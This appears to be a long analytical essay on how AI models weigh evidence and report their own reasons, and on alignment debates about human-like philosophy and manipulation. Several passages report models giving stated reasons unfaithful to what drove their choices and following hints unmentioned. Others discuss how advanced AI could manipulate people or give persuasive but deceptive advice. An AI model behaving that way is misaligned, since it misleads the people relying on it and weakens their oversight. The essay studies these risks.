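In 2026, AI systems also proved long-standing conjectures in mathematics. A computer checked every step of several of these proofs. A proof that passes such a check is correct even if the system that found it ignored useful hints, held on to a bad idea for hours or tried hundreds of approaches that failed. The checked proofs are therefore compatible with agents overlooking their own test results.

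Suppose only 1% of an agent's attempts at a problem are right. In 500 attempts, it has a better than 99% chance of being right at least once, and a perfect checker will accept only the correct attempts. Now suppose the agent proposes explanations of biological data, and the only available test accepts every correct explanation but also 5% of the wrong ones. From 500 attempts, about five correct explanations and 25 wrong ones will pass. About five out of six accepted explanations are then false, even though the agent produces correct ideas at the same rate in both cases.

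Ríos-García and colleagues found that when agents had to identify ions or molecules, the chance that all of four to six repeated runs would succeed was below 5%. This inconsistency is less of a problem for a mathematician with a proof checker, who needs only one run to succeed, than for a laboratory that can't tell good runs from bad ones and has to rely on whichever it gets.

A program can check a proof of a formal statement, but someone still has to make sure that the statement means what they think it does. People also have to judge whether the system chose sensible approaches and abandoned hopeless ones in good time, because the check doesn't show this. These choices affect how much time and money the search takes, and in an experimental science a wrong choice can also use up an irreplaceable sample.

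The closest thing to a proof checker in biology or chemistry is a new experiment. The agents in Takahara and Mizoguchi's study tested their final rules by predicting the structures of compounds they had not yet examined. This is a much stronger test than checking whether a rule fits the cases that suggested it. But the agents were predicting the results of a simulation program, and real crystals may not follow the same rules.

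## What models say about their own beliefs and reasons

Ruth can tell her father why she thinks the spot on his lung is harmless, and a language model that has read the same report can give reasons too. Unlike choices, these self-reports may mention influences that no experimenter thought to test, but they are reliable only if the speaker knows what influenced them. There are already reasons to doubt models' self-reports. Some models could identify the more reliable observer in the binder scenarios but ignored reliability when they answered, and others condemned a way of judging that they had used themselves.

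### How well people know their own reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977, *Telling More Than We Can Know*) asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

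In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", then answered quick questions, such as one asking them to name a detergent. The pairs doubled the average frequency of related answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could remember the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

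Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly have caused it, rather than by observing their own thinking. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the guests may just be drawing on a general idea of why people enjoy parties. In several experiments, people who had only read a description of the situation predicted much the same influences that participants reported. On this account, the reasons people give are right when the real cause happens to be a plausible one.

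The evidence has weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged. They chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The word pairs were probably only one of several causes, so a student who said they named Tide because their mother used it may have been partly right. A reply, *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), argues that their review of earlier research was selective and that participants may have been responding to what they thought the researchers wanted.

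People explained their choices much more accurately in newer experiments by Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), reported in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Each participant made 100 choices between two homes or two films that differed on nine attributes, such as size or kitchen quality, and then reported how much weight they had given to each attribute. The average correlation between these reports and the weights that best explained the choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films (1 would be a perfect match). About half of the people in the home studies relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were only slightly lower without them. Participants also described their own weights more accurately than observers who had seen all of their choices and could earn money for accuracy, so guessing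 plausible weights can't fully explain the participants' accuracy.

These findings are compatible, because people may know how much weight they give to what they regard as reasons and still miss other influences. People choosing a home think about its size, but hardly anyone would consider a stocking's place on the table a reason to buy it.

### The reasons models give for their choices

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, ran a similar comparison on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended thinking. In one set of problems, the model chose between two drugs with low, medium or high ratings for efficacy, safety, durability and how reliably patients take them. It then named the attribute that had mattered most. Other problems concerned public policies and software. Freedman and Toni fitted a formula to each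 model's choices on 400 problems:

log-odds of choosing A = constant + sum over attributes of weight × (A's level − B's level)

The "driver" is the attribute that adds most to the predicted choice. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 2 and safety a weight of 1.5. A drug that is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety gains 2 from efficacy and 3 from safety, so safety is the driver.

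On 100 new problems, the formula predicted 80.4% of the models' choices, so the choices followed a fairly stable pattern. The models' stated reasons matched the driver only 61.0% of the time. This figure understates how good the reasons were, because in the fifth of cases where the formula predicted the wrong drug, its driver favoured that drug, and a sensible reason for the model's actual choice could hardly match it. If all of those cases counted as mismatches, the reasons matched in about three quarters of the rest. However, the chosen drug is often better on only one or two attributes, and by a rough calculation, picking at random among those would match the driver about 60% of the time.

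Many of the mismatches also occurred when two attributes contributed almost equally. The model and the formula differed in 42% of those cases, compared with 11% of cases where one attribute clearly contributed the most.

The best evidence that the gap is real comes from an experiment by Freedman and Toni. In 314 cases where the stated reason differed from the driver, they hid the ratings for one or the other. Hiding the driver changed the model's choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the stated reason. The stated reasons therefore had some influence, but usually less than the drivers the formula had identified. Extended thinking brought stated reasons closer to drivers in three of the four models, but it had the opposite effect in Ministral-3-14B, whose choices also became harder to predict.

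Freedman and Toni call this combination of stable priorities and a partial ability to report them "superficial belief." They limit the claim to simple, artificial choices.

Models can do better at describing their preferences when researchers have trained known preferences into them. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary people with random preferences. For example, a model might learn to pick flats for "Macbeth", who likes low ceilings and dislikes quiet streets. The training examples showed the choices but not how much weight each feature carried. In new conversations, where the models couldn't look back at their choices, the weights they reported correlated with the ones they actually used at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, without this training, the correlation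 was close to zero.

Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to give correct reports for half of the imaginary people. For the other half, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also improved the models' reports of preferences they already had. The researchers don't claim that the models introspected, because learning to choose a certain way may also teach a model to describe itself that way. Both models date from 2024.

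### Whether stated probabilities fit a model's decisions

A probability stated by a model is also a self-report. If a model says that a patient has a 30% chance of heart disease, that number may or may not guide its diagnosis. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, looked for patterns that could not occur if the stated probabilities guided the model's decisions, whatever value the model placed on different outcomes. They tested GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on cases of heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. In separate conversations, each model estimated the probability of an illness and decided whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer.

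Their main test compares patients to whom a model gives the same probability of illness. Suppose it gives 100 patients a probability of 30%, and 30 of them turn out to be ill. If that number fully expresses the model's belief about their risk, the model should be no more likely to diagnose the illness in those 30 than in the other 70. If it is more likely to, its decisions used information that the stated probability left out. All 16 combinations of model and condition failed this test, but by very different amounts. Knowing who was ill reduced the error in predicting a model's decisions by 23% in the worst case, and by less than 1% or not at all in four others.

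Imprecise reporting could cause some of these failures. If a model's real estimates for two patients are 25% and 35% but it reports 30% for both, it would fail even if it always acted sensibly on its real estimates. When Yamin and colleagues repeated a question, the answers typically varied by nine or ten percentage points.

The models did better on simpler tests. As the stated probability rose, they became more likely to diagnose an illness than to rule it out, with clear exceptions only for Llama on diabetes. Decisions to defer were less orderly, though GPT-5 with high reasoning still had no clear violations. A belief also shouldn't depend on how someone will score it. Announcing a scoring rule changed GPT-5's and DeepSeek's probabilities about as much as asking again did, but it changed Llama's by about 22 points. Yamin and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which over half of the human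 participants failed a similar test.

Yamin and colleagues also checked whether a model's probabilities were consistent with each other. Suppose a model estimates that 40% of patients like this one have a certain symptom, and that the risk of illness is 50% with the symptom and 10% without it. Its overall estimate of the risk should then be 26% (0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10%). The models were usually much less consistent than a simple statistical program, and those that did well on the decision tests were not always more consistent. A stated probability can therefore help predict what a model will do even when it is inconsistent with the model's other probabilities. None of these tests can prove that a stated probability is the model's real belief. For example, an agent that chose its probabilities and actions at random would pass the main test.

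### How unsure models sound, and how unsure they are

Most answers express doubt in words. In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) distinguishes grounded expressions of doubt, such as "some studies suggest", from performed hesitancy, which only sounds cautious. Ending an essay by calling something "an open question", without saying what evidence is missing, would be an example of performed hesitancy. Bakhshi compared 75 essays by experts, 75 by other people and 75 by four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

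| Expressions per 100 sentences | Experts | Other people | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded doubt | 28 | 18 | 24 |
| Performed hesitancy | 6 | 6 | 11 |

The models expressed plenty of grounded doubt, but they added about twice as much empty hesitancy as people did. However, the models were told to acknowledge a counterargument and engage honestly with uncertainty, whereas the human essays came from magazines and websites. Bakhshi thinks this instruction made the models perform less hesitancy than usual, but it could also have produced some of it. The study used a language model to label the sentences and did not formally check its labels against human ones. It measured only wording, so it can't show whether the models were unsure of what they wrote.

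The probabilities a model gives to possible answers measure its uncertainty without relying on what it writes. A model that gives option A 90% is less uncertain than one that divides its probability evenly among four options. Moore, Roberts and Watson (2025), in *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, compared this kind of uncertainty with disagreement among people on 2,998 survey questions. The ten small models they tested tended to be more uncertain about questions that divided people, and for the best measures of uncertainty, the correlation was at least 0.5 in every model. But the models' rankings of the possible answers were almost unrelated to people's rankings.

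Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) found a weaker likeness in a larger follow-up, *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, which tested 30 models with up to 13 billion parameters on opinion, reading and general-knowledge questions. The correlations between the models' uncertainty and people's were weak to moderate. They were lower in models tuned to follow instructions, which fits the finding by Binz and colleagues that post-training makes models less like people. They almost disappeared when the models had to write an answer instead of choosing one.

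A model may resemble people internally in ways that its answers don't show. A simple program trained to predict human disagreement from the internal activity of Gemma 2 9B reached a correlation of about 0.6, compared with 0.32 for the best measure based on the model's output. But the program may have picked up information that the model doesn't use.

On general-knowledge questions, most of the models were also better calibrated than people. But the researchers inferred people's confidence from how long they took to answer and how much they disagreed with one another. People might have appeared better calibrated if they had been asked to state their confidence.

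### Acknowledging a user's false belief

Suppose someone says "I believe that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis" and then asks whether they believe it. The answer is yes, even though the claim is false, but GPT-4o replied that the question was undeterminable. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) found that 15 models confirmed a user's true beliefs 92.1% of the time and false ones only 54.4% of the time. The models did better, at 80.7%, when the false belief was someone else's. Suzgun and colleagues took such results as a sign that models distinguish poorly between belief and fact.

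Much of the problem depends on wording. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) asked ten open-weight models the same kind of question using 18 expressions. With "I believe", the models were 28 percentage points more accurate when the claim was true than when it was false. The gap was 50 points with "I vaguely remember", but with "I seriously doubt" the models were 14 points more accurate on false claims.

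That reversal is a useful clue. A model that checks the claim itself will find that a false claim deserves to be doubted, and so correctly answer "yes" to "Do I seriously doubt it?" For the same reason, it will wrongly answer "no" to "Do I believe it?" Nguyen and Salim call this task confusion. About 43% of the chains of thought they sampled mainly checked the facts. On false claims, those led to the right answer 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the others. To test whether fact-checking was the cause, they told the models either to do it or not to. These are the percentages of correct answers about false claims:

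| Expression | No instruction | Told to check facts | Told not to check facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe, think, suppose, am certain | 48.3 | 37.2 | 80.7 |
| Vaguely remember | 33.4 | 25.0 | 62.0 |
| Am 80% confident | 57.0 | 36.0 | 81.5 |
| Seriously doubt | 69.1 | 61.2 | 80.6 |

One sentence in the prompt improved the answers this much, so the models could probably distinguish belief from fact but answered the wrong question. A person might make the same mistake, because "Do I believe it?" is an odd question to ask right after saying that you do. However, the right answer was always "yes", so the instruction may also have made the models more likely to agree. Questions whose right answer is "no" would test this. Even with the instruction, about a fifth of the answers were still wrong for most expressions. Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading closed models.

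### What written reasoning can show

Nguyen and Salim could support their reading of the chains of thought with an experiment, but many studies have only the text. Researchers found in 2026 that models increasingly reach answers without writing out their reasoning. When less of the reasoning is written out, readers can conclude less from what the text omits, such as the test results missing from Ríos-García and colleagues' agent records. A model may also follow a user's hint without mentioning it.

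A model's written reasoning is still a good source of hypotheses. If a model writes that it chose a drug for its safety, a researcher can change the drug's safety rating and see whether the choice changes. A sensible explanation alone is poor evidence that nothing else affected the answer.

### Is the gap a likeness to people?

People and models both explain their choices with plausible reasons that only partly match the actual influences. Nisbett and Wilson compared people's explanations with observers' guesses, and the same comparison could help show whether the mismatch has the same cause in people and models. If self-reports are only plausible guesses, an observer who never made the choice should be able to guess the reasons just as well.

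Freedman and Toni's study contains a rough version of this comparison. In a fresh conversation, they asked the same model to rate how decisive each attribute was, without making a choice. The highest-rated attribute matched the one that drove the choice 61.3% of the time, almost exactly as often as the reasons given with a choice. Making the choice apparently didn't help the models identify what drove it, whereas the people in Morris and colleagues' experiments knew more about their choices than observers did. But the rater was the same model and may have weighted the attributes the same way, so a different model would be a fairer observer. The fine-tuned models in Plunkett and colleagues' study did have information about their preferences that the original models lacked, although those preferences were random, so nobody could have guessed them from common sense.

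The numbers for people and models aren't directly comparable either. Morris and colleagues calculated a correlation for each person and averaged them, while Plunkett and colleagues, who studied models, pooled 500 attributes from 100 kinds of choice. The people had also just made the choices they were describing and could remember them.

Both people and models can give a good reason that wasn't their main one. The underlying process may be similar too, but the evidence so far doesn't show that it is. In models, the size of the gap between the reason given and the main reason also depends on training, since a second round of fine-tuning on correct reports removed much of it in GPT-4o.

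## Whether AI systems should reason about evidence as people do

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Much of this work concerns a system's aims, but a system with good aims can still do harm if its beliefs are wrong. Suppose a hospital's AI system aims to keep patients well and reads the report on Anna and Ruth's father. If it gives too little weight to the words "probably harmless", it may recommend an operation he doesn't need, and a developer who looks only for bad aims won't find the fault.

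It isn't obvious whether an AI system that advises doctors should form beliefs as people do. If it makes human mistakes, the doctor who reviews its advice will often make the same ones and let them through. If it reasons differently, it may fail where no doctor would expect it to.

### Errors that a reviewer shares

Suppose the system and a doctor separately answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions about scans, and each gets 100 wrong. A specialist settles every disagreement correctly, so an error goes uncorrected only when both make it. If their errors are independent, the doctor is also wrong on about 10 of the system's 100 mistakes, and those 10 go uncorrected.

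Now suppose the system and the doctor both neglect base rates, which leads them to the same wrong answer on the same 50 scans. Each makes another 50 errors independently, and about three of these overlap by chance. About 53 wrong answers now get through, although neither is less accurate than before.

| | Independent errors | Half of the errors shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that get through | 10 | 53 | 100 |
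| Disagreements for the specialist | 180 | 95 | 0 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 1.2% | 5.8% | 10% |
| Weight of the doctor's agreement | 9.5 decibans | 2.6 decibans | 0 decibans |

The number of disagreements falls by almost half when the errors overlap. A hospital that judged the system by how often doctors agreed with it would therefore prefer the version that lets five times as many mistakes through. Adding reviewers helps only if they reason differently from one another. A second doctor with independent errors would cut the 10 mistakes to one, but a second doctor who also neglected base rates would not catch any of the 50 shared mistakes.

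People and models share some errors. People were wrong on about half of the explanation problems that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, but on only about one in six of those it got right. Similar people reviewing its answers would therefore catch fewer of its mistakes than their accuracy on the problems it got right would suggest. This overlap may matter less when a question has many possible answers, because a person and a model can then give different wrong answers, and the person can notice that they disagree.

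A reviewer usually reads the AI system's answer before forming a view. A persuasive explanation can then lead the reviewer into a mistake they wouldn't have made alone, so both can make the same error even if they reason very differently. A hospital could reduce this risk by asking doctors for their opinion before showing them the system's answer.

Using a second model as the reviewer doesn't guarantee an independent review either. The models that judged Reddit arguments agreed with one another more than with the people whose views the arguments addressed. When Zhang and Li used two leading models as judges, both models favoured agents that had ignored the data.

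Shared errors can also affect a whole society. In a comment on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, a July 2026 essay by the computer engineer Wei Dai, one reader suggests that moral progress comes partly from people with different blind spots pointing out one another's mistakes. The reader worries that a few very prolific and similar AI systems could dominate this exchange. Similarly, a patient who doubts one doctor can ask another, but the second opinion is worth much less if both doctors consulted the same model.

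### Errors that nobody expects

People predict one another by assuming familiar patterns of thought. Someone who admits that a fact weakens their conclusion will usually become less sure of it. In Sadhu and colleagues' conversations, however, GPT-5-mini usually kept its conclusions even after recognising that a new fact weakened them. A supervisor who checked that the model had understood the new fact, and assumed it would then revise its conclusion, would usually have been wrong.

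Making models reason more like people would make them easier to predict but could also lead them to share more of their supervisors' errors. Making them reason less like people could have the opposite effects. A supervisor needs a model whose errors differ from the supervisor's own and whose habits are known. If a forecaster always reacts to evidence twice as strongly as it should, anyone who knows this can correct for it. But many of the models' habits change with the wording of a question or the release of a new version, so this knowledge can quickly go out of date.

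### Extending human concepts to new cases

Neither risk is a reason to want human-like reasoning for its own sake. Joe Carlsmith comes closer to giving one in his January 2026 essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. He works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

People learn a concept such as honesty from a limited range of cases, but AI systems will have to apply it in situations no person has faced, partly because they will know and be able to do much more. Machine-learning researchers call this out-of-distribution generalisation, which means handling cases unlike those in the training data. Carlsmith thinks philosophers have long worked on a similar problem. They might propose that knowledge is justified true belief, then test this on someone who reads the right time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. That person has a justified true belief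 but doesn't seem to know the time, so either the definition or the intuition has to change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* credits John Rawls with proposing a method of this kind for ethics, in which people adjust their judgments about cases and their general principles until they fit together.

Carlsmith argues that there may be no single correct way to extend a concept. For example, people with different values disagree about whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, and even people who start from the same values could come to disagree by refining them in different ways. They may still care which way is used, because one of those ways is their own, even if they couldn't describe it. Carlsmith concludes that when AI systems extend human concepts, they need to do so in ways that people would endorse on reflection. Teaching them to do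 this may be less like teaching mathematics and more like bringing someone up in a culture.

Carlsmith uses "human-like" to describe reasoning that people would endorse on reflection. They would presumably not endorse confirmation bias, so his argument gives developers no reason to reproduce it. He also thinks that any intelligent species would do some kinds of reasoning in much the same way, such as working out whether a new technology is safe. His argument therefore has little bearing on how much a test result should change a belief. It matters more for questions such as what counts as presenting the result honestly or fairly.

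### Why manipulation is hard to leave to later

Carlsmith's main example is manipulation. Brainwashing is clearly manipulative, but it is much harder to tell when emotional rhetoric is manipulative. He thinks advanced AI systems will face unclear cases constantly, because they will be able to predict and control people's reactions far better than parents can with children or advertisers with customers. If such systems ended up systematically manipulating people, he would regard that as an existential catastrophe, one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

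An AI system that is unsure whether it is being manipulative can't always ask. The situation may be too complicated to explain, or there may be no time. Asking can also influence the answer. Suppose a system can predict that Anna will approve an operation if it mentions a 90% chance of success, and refuse if it mentions a 10% chance of failure. Both descriptions are true, but the system determines her answer by choosing which one to mention. If it mentions both, it still has to decide which to put first.

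The order of evidence raises the same difficulty. The models in the Old Bailey experiments convicted more often when the strongest evidence came first, partly because they gave verdicts before seeing the rest. A person who stops reading early can be swayed in the same way. A system that can predict when someone will stop can change their conclusion by reordering the evidence, without saying anything false.

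Carlsmith divides the problem into capability, which is being able to do philosophy that people would endorse, and disposition, which is actually doing it. He expects capability to arrive eventually, because a system better than people at everything would also be better at working out how people would extend their concepts. But the earlier systems that researchers use in safety work might not have it yet. Disposition worries him more, because a superintelligent system could know exactly what people would call manipulative and still act on some other standard.

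Some current models show a simpler version of this gap. Qwen3.5-27B could identify the more accurate observer in the binder scenarios but hardly used this information until the prompt included a rule to do so. The researchers could see the gap because they knew the observers' records. Ethical reasoning is harder to grade. Carlsmith points out that ethics offers no feedback comparable to checking a forecast against what eventually happened. Even if philosophers come to agree, they could be wrong.

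### How much likeness safety requires

Carlsmith thinks some people exaggerate the role of philosophy in alignment. It takes no subtle reasoning to see that an AI system shouldn't kill everyone, lie about its motives or copy itself out of its developers' control. On many other questions, a system that is unsure can ask. People also often get philosophical questions wrong, from whether a hot dog is a sandwich to whether a remark was dishonest, and they can usually recover from the mistake.

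A system's concept does not have to match the human one exactly, either. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that follows "schmonesty", a slightly inhuman version of honesty, and extends it by slightly inhuman reasoning. It could still behave honestly in all the cases that matter. His preceding essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, similarly argues that motives have to produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations a system actually meets, but need not be especially human to do so. A closer match matters when a case is both unclear and important, since small differences between two concepts can then lead to different actions.

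Developers could therefore begin with systems that don't go rogue and use them for work that doesn't require a close match. Those systems could then help with harder questions, such as how to govern the settlement of space. This plan works less well for manipulation, because researchers would already be relying on systems capable of manipulating them.

One reader objected that a world in which this example could actually arise would be "absurdly dangerous", and that the essay is inconsistent about whether to prepare for very powerful AI or limit it. The objection is fair in that a good concept of manipulation is a poor substitute for limits on what a system can do. But milder versions of the problem already exist, since any assistant that summarises evidence for a family has to decide what to put first.

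### Objections to a human standard

In another reply to *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Dai argues that Carlsmith understates the difficulties. Feedback from people is slow and expensive, and there is no final way to settle who is right. Human ratings may also become unsafe to rely on once a much more capable system is optimising for them. Dai is so far unimpressed by scalable oversight, the use of AI to help people supervise systems more capable than they are. The result could be AI systems that outperform people in most areas but have poor or distorted philosophical judgment, and people might discover the problem too late to stop it. Dai later saw one narrow way to avoid this, which is for the systems themselves to recognise that they are bad at philosophy and understand why this matters.

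Dai also objects to using human philosophy as the model, because people disagree so much, even within a single tradition, that many of them must be wrong. A developer would have to impose one tradition on everybody or have AI systems reproduce the whole range of disagreement, and Dai finds neither acceptable. Another reader added that humans also produced the Aztec worldview, so "human-like" rules out very little.

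Carlsmith's condition that people must endorse the reasoning on reflection partly answers this, because people might give up many of their errors if they thought about them longer. But he accepts that people could reflect in different ways and reach different conclusions. He rightly treats this as part of the familiar question of whom an AI system should be aligned with, but that does not make the problem any easier.

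In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai goes further and argues that people are at present too flawed to serve safely as builders, overseers or alignment targets for powerful AI. Dai says people are bad at philosophy, don't notice that they are, and are easily misled by flattery or plausible arguments, among other flaws. Dai proposes that people spend a long period trying to correct themselves before building such systems. Even protecting people from AI persuasion may require a better understanding of how philosophy works, and Dai thinks in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that reaching it could take several decades.

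Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, raised the narrower objection that it may be a mistake to include reflective equilibrium in the definition of human-like philosophy, because that method lets a strong intuition about a case count against a principle. DiGiovanni would rather ask whether the principle is plausible in itself, and elsewhere criticises philosophers for judging theories of rational choice by whether they give the expected answers. DiGiovanni acknowledges that Carlsmith says only that philosophers "typically" use the method. Still, the choice would matter in training, because a system rewarded for matching people's intuitions about cases could learn their biases along with their values.

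### Choosing rules by their results

The researcher Carl Shulman has proposed a way to choose rules of reasoning without using human habits as the standard. *Can AI do philosophy?*, a July 2026 guest post for the research organisation Forethought, calls it "the Carl plan". Forethought identifies the author as Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog.

Developers would first train several superintelligent systems under different epistemic constitutions, or sets of rules for forming beliefs. One system might rely heavily on intuitions about particular cases, while another might prefer general principles. They might also differ in how much they value a simple theory over one that fits the data more closely. Developers would then compare the systems on questions whose answers people can check, in areas such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting. Finally, they would ask the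 most successful systems questions whose answers nobody can check, and trust what they say.

The plan doesn't require people to agree beforehand on which rules are best, and a system could win with rules that no person would have thought of. It also uses other subjects to collect the kind of feedback that Carlsmith finds missing in ethics. It assumes that rules that work in one kind of subject will also work in another.

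Bentham's Bulldog supports this assumption with an analogy. Evolution didn't select people for solving philosophical puzzles, but it gave them general reasoning that lets them make some progress in philosophy, so success on checkable tasks might do the same for AI. The analogy is weaker for anyone who agrees with Dai that people are bad at philosophy. A small experiment on whether learning carries over to a new subject is also discouraging. When Igoe and colleagues tested their trained forecasting model in a new area of biology, it kept much of its improvement in calibration but almost none of its improvement in telling true hypotheses from false ones.

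The most serious objection is that good reasoning may make a person's beliefs consistent without making them true, if the person starts from the wrong intuitions. Suppose two AI systems make equally good forecasts, but one starts from the view that a pig's pain matters as much as a person's and the other from the view that it hardly matters. This difference may never affect a forecast about the weather or an election, so no number of such tests could show which system to trust about experiments on pigs. More generally, the tests can only select between rules that give different answers to the test questions.

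Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the plan might fail for this reason but thinks the training might also improve the intuitions. Human intuitions often go wrong because of known biases, such as neglecting the scale of a problem that is hard to picture, and a superintelligent system presumably wouldn't do that. This is a good reply when the faulty intuition comes from a mistake about facts or numbers. It doesn't help with the two systems that disagree about pigs, since both could understand exactly how many animals suffer and how much.

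A related worry is that a system unable to feel pain might not understand why pain is bad. Bentham's Bulldog replies that models trained on human text pick up many human intuitions, and that current models already agree that pointless, intense pain is bad. But then the winning system would have gotten its moral starting points from people, and its forecasting record would be little evidence that those starting points are correct.

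Some readers of the Forethought post wanted to change the plan. One argued that developers should judge rules by whether they are plausible in themselves, as well as by their past results. Bentham's Bulldog suggested adding test questions whose answers nobody can check but people are confident about. The first reader thought this an improvement but pointed out that someone still has to decide which answers are right, and by what method. The plan would then rely on human judgment for the same questions on which it was supposed to do without it.

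Bentham's Bulldog would also combine the views of several successful systems and put more trust in the conclusions they share. As the scan example shows, agreement is strong evidence when the systems' errors are independent, but systems trained on the same human text may agree because they learned the same mistake from it. Giving them different constitutions doesn't remove a starting point they all share. If they do converge, a useful check would be whether systems trained on different material reach the same conclusion.

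The post also describes a plan in which philosophers grade AI systems and the best of these systems grade the next, more capable generation. This works only if each grader can recognise philosophy that is better than its own. In a later interview, Forethought's Fin Moorhouse doubted that such repeated evaluation would work well enough. Bentham's Bulldog doesn't promise that any of these plans will succeed, and puts at about 60% the chance that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions.

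A system with excellent judgment would be of little use if people couldn't tell it from one that was persuasive but deceptive. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman said that society may need to work hard on its ability to test whether AI advice is honest, and that this ability should grow faster than AI disinformation and propaganda. A system's record on questions with checkable answers would be one such test, and people could use it long before any system was superintelligent.

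### Questions of fact and questions people help to settle

Carlsmith's and Shulman's ideas fit different kinds of question. Whether the spot on the father's lung is cancer doesn't depend on how anyone thinks about it, so a system should use whatever rules most often get such answers right, even if no person reasons that way. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Robert Wiblin interviewed, wants to train AI this way. His "Scientist AI" would learn to model what is true, whereas present systems learn to predict what people would say or to give answers that people rate highly.

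Whether a message manipulates its reader depends partly on which kinds of influence people would accept if they thought about it carefully. An AI system that applied its own concept of manipulation instead, even consistently, would not be judging whether the message is manipulative in this sense.

A question doesn't belong in the second group just because nobody can check the answer. Nobody can observe stars that have moved beyond the visible universe, but there is surely a fact about whether they still exist. One reader of the Forethought post noted that people are confident they do because the edge of what is visible from Earth has no special importance in well-tested physics. Shulman's plan seems well suited to such cases, since the answer depends on the same rules that people have come to trust in physics.

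| Question | Can anyone check the answer? | Does human judgment help to settle it? | Better guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the spot on the lung cancer? | Yes, with a biopsy | No | Rules with a good record |
| Do stars beyond the visible universe still exist? | No | No | Rules with a good record in physics |
| Does this message manipulate its reader? | In part | Yes | Reasoning that people would endorse |
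| May people use pigs in medical experiments? | No | Philosophers disagree | Depends on what morality is |

Many practical questions contain both kinds. To decide whether a message is manipulative, a system has to predict what the reader will believe after reading it, and the most accurate method is best for that. It then has to judge whether this way of changing the reader's mind is acceptable, and Carlsmith's argument applies to that judgment. A system could do well at one part and badly at the other, so developers should test the two parts separately.

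The last row of the table is the hardest. Dai pointed out in a November 2025 comment that if there are objective moral truths, an AI system should find and follow them, and aligning it with human values would be pointless. If there are none, a system designed to follow them would be disastrous. Nobody knows which is true, so building a powerful system that depends on either answer would be risky.

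Bentham's Bulldog thinks that AI would have an easier task if morality does depend on human attitudes, because what people would value under certain conditions can be verified. That may be too optimistic. Readers of *The Long (Self-)Correction* debated whether thinking longer reveals people's values or creates them. One compared reflection to searching for the prime factors of a very large number, where even a careful search can miss one. Another replied that a number's factors don't depend on the method used to find them, while for values, the result of a process that people endorse may itself be the goal. The outcome could also depend on something as arbitrary as whether a person read world history or Western philosophy first. Order effects are errors under Bayes' rule, but there is no comparable formula for what the person should have concluded here.

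When the chances of a test result are known, Bayes' rule fixes its weight, and a system that copied human conservatism in updating beliefs would be wrong. But how sure to be before acting depends on how bad each mistake would be. An AI system could tell Anna and Ruth's father that the chance of cancer is 20%, and it should get that number by the best method available. Whether 20% justifies an operation depends on how he weighs the danger of surgery against the danger of waiting, which the system would have to learn from him.

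## Which rules of evidence to give an AI system, and how to train them in

Every language model already has habits in how it treats evidence, whether or not its developers chose them. Loi calls these habits implicit epistemic policies and thinks developers should replace them with written rules that anyone can inspect and dispute. In his exploratory runs, Claude Sonnet 4 ended one conversation by writing that an argument's strength should depend on its reasoning and evidence, whoever makes it. It ended another conversation, in which its ratings had varied by 0.40, by writing that it is important to consider the source. Both are good advice in some situations, but the model didn't explain when each applies.

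Loi argues that one obvious remedy, telling models to ignore sources, would itself be a substantive rule about evidence, and often a bad one. Someone who ignores sources gives a careful witness and a habitual liar the same weight. A reader can check a mathematical proof without knowing who wrote it, but can't check a stranger's account of a closed meeting that way.

### Two kinds of constitution

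Loi contrasts two ways of writing an epistemic constitution. Under the "Platonic" option, developers assume there is one correct standard of reasoning and specify it in advance. The system judges arguments on their logic and evidence alone, and auditors check its answers against the standard. The name comes from Karl Popper's criticism of political philosophies in which an authority claims special access to the truth. Under the "Liberal" option (unrelated to party politics), developers set fair procedures instead. The system may take an argument's source into account, but it must give reasons that others can examine and apply the same rules to all sides.

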